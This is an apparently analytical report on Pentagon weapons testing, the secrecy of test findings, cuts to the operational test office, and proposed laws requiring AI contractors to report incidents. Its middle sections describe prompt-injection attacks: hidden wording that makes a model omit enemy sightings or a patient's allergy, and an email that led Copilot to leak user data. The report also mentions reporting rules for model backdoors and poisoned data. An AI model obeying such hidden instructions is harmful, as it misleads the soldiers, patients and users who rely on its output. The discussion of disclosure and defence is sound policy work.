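The Pentagon restricted other information that summer. It marked a whole GAO report on the F-35 fighter as controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but can't be released to the public. That had not happened in two decades of yearly F-35 reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). The American Historical Association (AHA, 2026) protested a memo of 4 August that restricted public access to the Pentagon's database of technical reports.

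Tom Christie, who ran the test office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity about an earlier decision to keep the office's report off the website. He said the thinking was, "Why advertise that our weapons don't work." He favoured putting the reports back online, because the law already allows a classified version for anything too sensitive to publish.

### Was the removal legal?

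POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws. Under section 139, if the director sends Congress a classified or controlled report, Congress must also receive a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Congress added those words in December 2022, probably in response to an earlier dispute. Warren had objected to the Pentagon's plan to limit the detail in the public version, according to Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*.

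Section 139 covers what Congress receives but doesn't require online publication. *Public availability of Department of Defense reports required by law*, another section of the U.S. Code, requires the Pentagon to post such reports online "to the maximum extent practicable". It exempts reports containing information that the Secretary of Defense determines should stay private in the interest of national security.

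Hegseth could rely on that exemption, though the reported explanations don't mention a formal determination. The exemption would be awkward to apply to reports that the test office wrote for release and left online for years. The critics therefore have a strong case about what Congress intended, but a win in court is less certain.

### When a hospital uses the same model

Secrecy about the drone's panels mostly affects the armed forces, because finding camouflaged tanks has little civilian use. A weakness in a commercial language model can affect many more people. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Several of them sell similar models to the public.

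Suppose a red team finds hidden wording that makes the model at headquarters leave enemy sightings out of its summaries, and the Pentagon classifies the wording so that no enemy can copy it. A hospital using the same model wouldn't know that similar wording could make its summaries leave out a patient's allergy. Other companies' models may be vulnerable too, since some attacks in the CAISI contest worked on many models.

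Hiding the weakness from the vendor also leaves the army exposed, because the vendor may be the only one who can retrain the model.

Publishing the wording of an attack is also risky, because many weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix. Attackers could use the published attack for as long as people use the model. With other software, the company can often release a patch before attackers learn how a flaw works.

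### Two procedures designed for software

Civilian researchers usually handle software flaws through *coordinated disclosure*. The finder tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a patch, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. The Pentagon's disclosure programme lets outsiders report flaws in its public systems this way.

Coordinated disclosure can work for products built around a language model. In 2025 the security firm Aim Labs privately told Microsoft that a malicious email could make the company's Copilot assistant leak a user's data. Microsoft fixed the product on its own servers, and the details became public afterwards. But the fix blocked only one route through one product, and language models in general could still follow hidden instructions. A researcher who finds an attack that works on six companies' models also has no single vendor to tell.

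The government has a separate procedure, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, for flaws that its own agencies discover. The White House published the procedure's charter in 2017. An agency submits a flaw that is new and not publicly known, and representatives of several agencies weigh its usefulness for spying, policing and military operations against the danger to the product's users. They can decide to tell the vendor or to keep the flaw secret, and they reconsider the secret flaws every year.

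Neither procedure clearly covers weaknesses in models. The charter's definition of a vulnerability is broad, but it excludes the misuse of a product's existing features. A prompt injection is arguably such a misuse, because it exploits the model's ordinary ability to follow instructions. The charter also doesn't explain how to treat a weakness that dozens of models share and nobody knows how to repair.

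Companies that want to warn each other face a similar legal gap. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) argued that companies may share information about cyber threats but have no comparable legal framework for AI-specific risks. Banks proposed protecting AI companies from antitrust claims when they share such warnings in good faith. A planned federal clearinghouse, outlined in *Cloud, Cyber, and AI Capabilities*, would coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and decide which need fixing first, but the outline doesn't mention weaknesses in AI models.

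### Seventy-two hours to tell the Pentagon

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed making large AI contractors report problems to the Pentagon. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions, Vincent reports. In 2025 four leading AI companies won contracts worth up to $200 million each. Those contracts would reach the threshold if the Pentagon counted their maximum value, but might not if it counted only money spent.

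A covered company would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. A company could therefore delay this deadline by taking a month to decide whether a jailbreak is material. Companies would also have to describe their security practices, disclose who has access to the weights, and certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate.

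Banks wants the Pentagon to be able to spot insider threats, and Gillibrand says it is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". The bill was a proposal on 8 October and doesn't appear to have become law since. If it passed, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations. Banks also worked on language for the annual defence bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

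An earlier bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (Gillibrand, 2026), has the same two time limits but a stricter trigger. It would start the seven days when a company discovers behaviour that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. It would also explicitly require companies to report poisoned training data within 72 hours and backdoors within seven days. PolicyRisk (2026) lists the bill as introduced.

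Under Gillibrand's earlier bill, company reports would go to Cyber Command, the NSA's AI Security Center and the Pentagon's AI office, among others, and the armed services committees would get a notice within seven days. The operational test office isn't on the list, although a newly reported backdoor might invalidate its test results. The Secretary could add the office to the list.

A less strict House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), would provide voluntary guidance on insider threats for AI contractors, with no deadlines for reporting incidents. It would also cover smaller companies, possibly including the supplier of the drone's image model, which might never win a $100 million contract.

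The reporting duties in both Senate bills would require companies to report to the government. A vendor would have to tell the Pentagon about a jailbreak, but these duties wouldn't require a military red team that found one to tell the vendor or warn the hospital.

### Between secrecy and publication

Keeping a weakness secret works best when someone uses the time to fix it. Suppose an enemy has a 5% chance each month of discovering the panel weakness. If the supplier fixes the drone in six months, the enemy has about a 26% chance of finding the weakness first. If the repair takes three years because nobody outside the programme is asking about it, the chance rises to about 84% (1 − 0.95^36). Publishing the panel design on the first day would be worse than either delay, but telling people who can demand a repair may be better than telling nobody.

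Past failures support the case for disclosure. Greg Williams of POGO told Responsible Statecraft that Congress created the test office partly because soldiers and marines had died in Vietnam while using M16 rifles. The military had rushed the rifles to troops without resolving known problems with jamming. The Pentagon's long lists of open cybersecurity recommendations also suggest that secret findings aren't always acted on quickly. Still, a panel weakness gets worse when an enemy reads about it, unlike a design flaw in a rifle.

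One compromise is to publish facts about the test but not how the attack worked. A public entry on the drone could include the fact that four specialists attacked its image model for six weeks using a captured drone, and whether the test was adequate. It could disclose whether a serious weakness remained, though that might encourage an enemy to look harder. Cleared members of Congress would get the miss rate and the repair date.

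The Pentagon could also publish the details once the supplier has fixed the weakness or the army has retired the model. Some weaknesses may never have a fix, so an official should have to review the secrecy on a set date and justify extending it.

For a commercial model, the Pentagon could share the attack with cleared staff at the vendor and let them repair the model for every customer without explaining why. An enemy can sometimes find a software flaw by comparing the versions before and after a patch, but this is probably harder with a retrained model because so many weights change at once. The repair would protect customers who receive updates automatically, but a hospital that had chosen to stay on the older version would not know it had a reason to switch.

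## How often does adversarial testing happen before fielding?

Nobody publishes a figure for how often red teams attack American weapons before troops receive them. The best public evidence is the annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which has entries on individual programmes. Many entries mention cyber tests, and some give dates, so readers can count the tests.

The count leaves out many programmes because they are not on the office's oversight list, which held 173 systems at the end of September 2025. Only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts were on the list in February 2026, according to Military Times (2026). The count also misses most classified tests. If an entry doesn't mention a cyber test, testers may have run one in an earlier year or reported it in a classified annex, or the equipment may have nothing to hack.

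In GAO's 2018 review, one programme had fixed few of its known weaknesses, which shows that testing can take place and change little. GAO's 2026 annual assessment found immature technology in many middle-tier programmes, which can leave testers with nothing close to the final product to attack until late in a short schedule.

### A count of 38 programmes

The fiscal year 2025 report has 38 entries on joint and Army programmes. In the count below, a programme is "tested" if its entry describes a completed adversarial assessment or reports a cyber finding by 30 September 2025. It is "partly tested" if testers left out parts of the system, skipped planned events or collected too little data. It has "no results yet" if its entry discusses operational cyber testing of the current system but reports no results.

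| Operational cyber testing | Programmes | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Tested | 9 | Precision Strike Missile, Javelin launch unit |
| Partly tested | 5 | F-35 fighter, an Army air-defence launcher |
| No results yet | 5 | Dark Eagle hypersonic missile, Sentinel A4 radar |
| Entry doesn't mention it | 19 | Body armour, Stryker vehicles |

The share of systems tested is between 24% (9 of 38), if testers attacked none of the 19 systems in the last row, and 74% (28 of 38), if they attacked all 19. The public record can't narrow that range much, but it shows that at least ten of the programmes had incomplete cyber testing or no results.

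The 19 entries that don't mention adversarial testing are less alarming than they look, because 14 concern programmes that the Pentagon cancelled or dropped from oversight. Of the other five, one covers helmets and body armour, and another is mostly about a new rubber track for an armoured vehicle. The count excludes Navy, Air Force and Space Force programmes, which could have a different pattern.

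A system can count as tested even if it failed. One of the nine issues digital certificates to Pentagon users and devices. DOT&E found that the part for devices could not survive attack by a moderately capable opponent. The programme dealt with all the problems except one, but did not run another operational cyber test of the device part before the decision on full deployment.

Across all the services, the office judged the survivability of 12 systems in fiscal 2025 and found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable. The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. It also reviewed testing of every kind in 26 evaluations and found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The shortcomings included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, and tests on equipment that differed from what troops would receive. Some testers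 were also not allowed to carry out cyber attacks on certain networks or subsystems.

### Before the decision or after it?

Five of the nine tested systems are weapons or combat equipment. DOT&E's dates show that four of these five were attacked in testing before fielding, though not always before production.

| System | Adversarial assessment | Production decisions |
|---|---|---|
| LTAMDS, an air-defence radar | Between July and December 2024 | Low-rate production approved in April 2025 |
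| Precision Strike Missile | May 2025 | Low-rate production approved in July 2025 |
| AN/APR-39E(V)2, which warns helicopter crews of enemy radar | March 2024 | Low-rate production began in December 2023; full-rate decision still to come |
| Javelin launch unit | July to August 2025 | Production decision in October 2024; fielding planned for early 2026 |

The fifth is the Army's new squad rifle and machine gun, which use the same model of sight, with a ballistic computer and a wireless link. The Army began fielding them in March 2024 but didn't carry out their operational assessment until October. If the cyber results came from that assessment, some soldiers had the sight for months before anyone knew how well it withstood cyberattack.

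LTAMDS shows that early adversarial testing is possible even for a complicated weapon. The Army ran a cooperative and an adversarial assessment on prototypes, and the test office reported the results in the same month as the production decision. In principle, the programme could still change the design.

The Army planned to send two specially configured radars to Guam in fiscal 2027, after another round of tests in 2026 that would not include cybersecurity. The radars tested in 2024 may be similar enough for the old results to apply, but a different configuration can introduce new weaknesses, and the planned tests wouldn't find them.

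The Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability, a launcher meant to shoot down cruise missiles and drones, is a clearer case of fielding ahead of testing. In 2024, testers examined the cyber defences of the launcher and its missile magazine, but did not test the launcher together with the radar, command post and network it needs to find a target. The Army still deployed prototypes to South Korea in fiscal 2025, with more cyber testing planned for the following year. Commanders may have had good reason to want the launcher quickly, but the test office said it could not determine how well the system would resist a cyber attack.

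### Testing the parts without the whole

The same problem affects US Cyber Command on a larger scale. Its Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture is meant to link the software that American cyber forces use to collect data, plan operations, train and gain access to targets. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* lists six main components, several of which are on the software pathway and have their own development schedules.

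Components of the architecture continued to reach users in fiscal 2025 after limited operational testing, most of which concerned resilience to cyberattack. The platform for carrying out operations went through several cyber resilience tests, and the training platform had regular operational and cyber resilience tests. But no one ran an operational test of the whole architecture in fiscal 2024 or 2025.

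Testing components separately leaves out the connections between them. Six components can have up to 15 pairwise connections. An intruder might enter through a weakly defended tool and use its trusted connection to reach a database that resisted every direct attack. Separate tests can show that the tool is weak and the database is strong without revealing the route between them.

According to DOT&E, there wasn't enough data to evaluate whether Cyber Command's architecture could continue its missions under cyber attack. The services' test agencies couldn't keep up with constantly changing software, so the services kept fielding capabilities without sufficient testing. Cyber Command has begun to respond by improving its requirements for the architecture as a whole and choosing a lead test agency. DOT&E also approved a test strategy in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and wants dedicated tests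 on a regular schedule.

If a drone's model is updated every month, its buyer might have a recent test of the model, an older test of the radio and no test of the two together.

### Has anyone attacked the AI model?

None of the 38 joint and Army entries describes an adversarial test of an AI model. The cyber assessments they mention are attacks on computers, networks and connected equipment.

The entry closest to the reconnaissance drone is for the Army's Air Launched Effects, small drones that aircraft release in flight. They are meant to detect and report threats, act as decoys and work in swarms that reassign tasks when a drone is lost. An enemy would have obvious reasons to deceive them. DOT&E put the programme on its oversight list in February 2023, but the Army cancelled an operational demonstration planned for summer 2024 because the technology was immature. In July 2025 the Army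 moved the programme to the urgent acquisition pathway, and DOT&E dropped it from the list.

The Pentagon's manual on AI testing applies to every acquisition pathway, so any duty to test the drones against evasion remained after they left the oversight list. But leaving the list meant that the office responsible for the manual no longer directly supervised their tests.

Most public cases outside these entries involve other kinds of testing. In the Pentagon's crowdsourced exercise on medical chatbots, participants attacked commercial language models, and the Pentagon's Cyber Assessment Program listed three AI events in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Neither record shows a red team attacking the model in a particular weapon before the Pentagon bought it.

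The gap in the 38 entries is only weak evidence about what testers do in private. The AI manual dates from December 2024, and some of the tests in the report followed plans the office had approved before then. A system can also contain an image model that its public entry doesn't mention. The office has shown signs of interest, and in fiscal 2025 it completed work for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems. Still, the entries contain no public example for a buyer to copy.

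### Why tests come late or not at all

Adversarial testing is sometimes delayed because the equipment isn't ready. In early 2025 the Army held the first phase of operational testing for its Sentinel A4 radar without any production-representative radars. It postponed cyber and electronic-warfare tests to a second phase, planned for early 2026, when it expected to have one production radar and two older prototypes. If the production radar broke down, the testers would have no production-representative radar to attack.

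Testing an early version of a system can leave a gap in testing that lasts for years. This happened with the Small Diameter Bomb II, whose cyber test shortfalls from fiscal 2019 remained in fiscal 2025.

Several causes combined to limit cyber testing of the F-35. DOT&E reports that testers carried out three of the nine cyber events scheduled for fiscal 2025, mainly because the cyber test team had lost many of its people. The programme's funding priorities also limited testing. The only aircraft available for these tests were permanently grounded ones that developers also used for software work, so testers had to avoid attacks that might disrupt them. A retired test aircraft was meant to solve this problem, but its transfer was late. By then the American services had received 812 F-35s.

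The shortage of red teams and the need to find a host make lost test dates harder to replace. In fiscal 2025, developers released four updates to the Global Command and Control System, which gives commanders a shared picture of friendly and enemy forces. But the Pentagon postponed both the cooperative and the adversarial assessment because the command chosen to host them wasn't available. The test office had called for these assessments in its two previous annual reports.

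Some tests have no budget. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing, didn't fund operational tests of its identity-management system in fiscal 2025 and didn't plan to fund operational tests of the hubs that will connect that system to others. A flaw in those hubs could affect every service that relies on them to check who is logging in.

Policy reinforces these delays. The Pentagon's rules for the major and middle-tier pathways, where most of the money for weapons goes, largely omit the early, repeated testing that GAO also found missing from programmes' plans. The rules for the software and urgent pathways include some of it. The Pentagon and the services fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Some planned revisions won't be finished until the end of 2027 or January 2028.

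A programme can move to a faster pathway without being tested less. In September 2025 the Army moved its CH-47F Block II Chinook helicopter from the major pathway to the middle tier. The programme kept the test master plan that the operational test office had approved two months earlier, and the office still expects to report on an operational demonstration. The Air Launched Effects programme also changed pathway, but it left the oversight list. The difference suggests that testing is protected less by the pathway than by continued oversight from an independent office.

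### A smaller test office

That office shrank sharply in 2025. On 27 May Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian workforce and to end contractor support within seven days. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that he called some of its functions "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory" and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

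| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 ordered; 45 by September 2025 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The last row divides the number of programmes on the list by the number of civilian posts, which was originally 126 and had fallen to 45 by September 2025. It is a rough guide because it counts all civilian posts, including administrative ones, and leaves out military staff. The number of programmes per post nearly doubled even though the list became much shorter.

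Hegseth defends faster weapons buying in much the same way as faster adoption of AI. When he announced changes to the acquisition system in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Military Times reports. The services' test agencies carry out most tests, so a smaller test office doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests.

Acquisition risk can become operational risk, which weakens Hegseth's argument. If nobody discovers that an enemy can disable a launcher through its network, the soldiers who depend on it still face that danger without knowing it.

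In June 2026 GAO reported that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The office's action officers, who follow individual programmes, told the auditors they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps. The officers also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had less of the secure office space needed for classified work.

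The cuts affected some areas more than others. The office created new units for cyber and for space, which gained staff faster than most other units, but it abolished the directorate that dealt with policy and emerging technologies. Military Times doesn't report which unit took over AI. If the abolished directorate handled AI work, the office may have protected its oversight of network attacks better than its oversight of attacks on models.

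GAO found a greater risk that weapons with undocumented shortfalls would reach troops, but it found no confirmed case. That offers some reassurance, though undocumented shortfalls are hard for auditors to find.

DOT&E's own report shows some direct effects of the cuts. In August 2025, a Pentagon test command assessed the cyber defences of the department's office software for sensitive unclassified data. DOT&E couldn't send anyone to observe because it was short of staff. That summer, it also neither approved the final plan for an operational test of new medical-record software nor observed the test, citing personnel constraints after the reorganisation. Both tests went ahead, but the cuts left them without an independent observer.

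An observer is useful because a test can go wrong even when its plan looks adequate. A red team might lose half its time waiting for a password, or controllers might stop an attack before it affects the mission. The people who ran the test may report such problems candidly, but they can omit them more easily if nobody else was there.

### Which programmes left the list?

The list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, so the fall to 173 was unusual. Staff shortages may explain some of it, but many programmes had reached a natural end. DOT&E dropped 14 of the 38 joint and Army programmes in the count above, 13 of them in July 2025. For example, the Army had cancelled the M10 Booker combat vehicle and planned no significant upgrades to its Stryker vehicles.

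Other removals are harder to explain. A chemical weapons detector left the list in July because its development had "stabilized", although the programme still had to retest hardware and software changes before a full-rate production decision planned for March 2026. A navigation system for Army vehicles left that month for the same reason. The Army had already fielded it to Stryker brigades, but had yet to test it on armoured brigades' vehicles or decide whether to field it there.

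These removals make a public record of test results less likely. They don't prove that anyone skipped a test, since the Army can test equipment without the office's direct supervision.

In the August letter, Senator Warren's office also asked Hegseth how far the staff cuts had influenced the removals, whether the services or defence companies had helped choose the programmes, and for the analysis behind the estimated savings. According to the letter, the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation by May 2026.

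Congress has taken some steps to protect the office. In fiscal 2024 it provided $10.6 million for more oversight of middle-tier programmes, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out his legal duties. Another law required the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not reported by May 2026.

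GAO made no formal recommendations in its review of the cuts, but it asked whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes and others that aren't classed as major. It also asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data, so that the office doesn't lose access again when a single contract ends.
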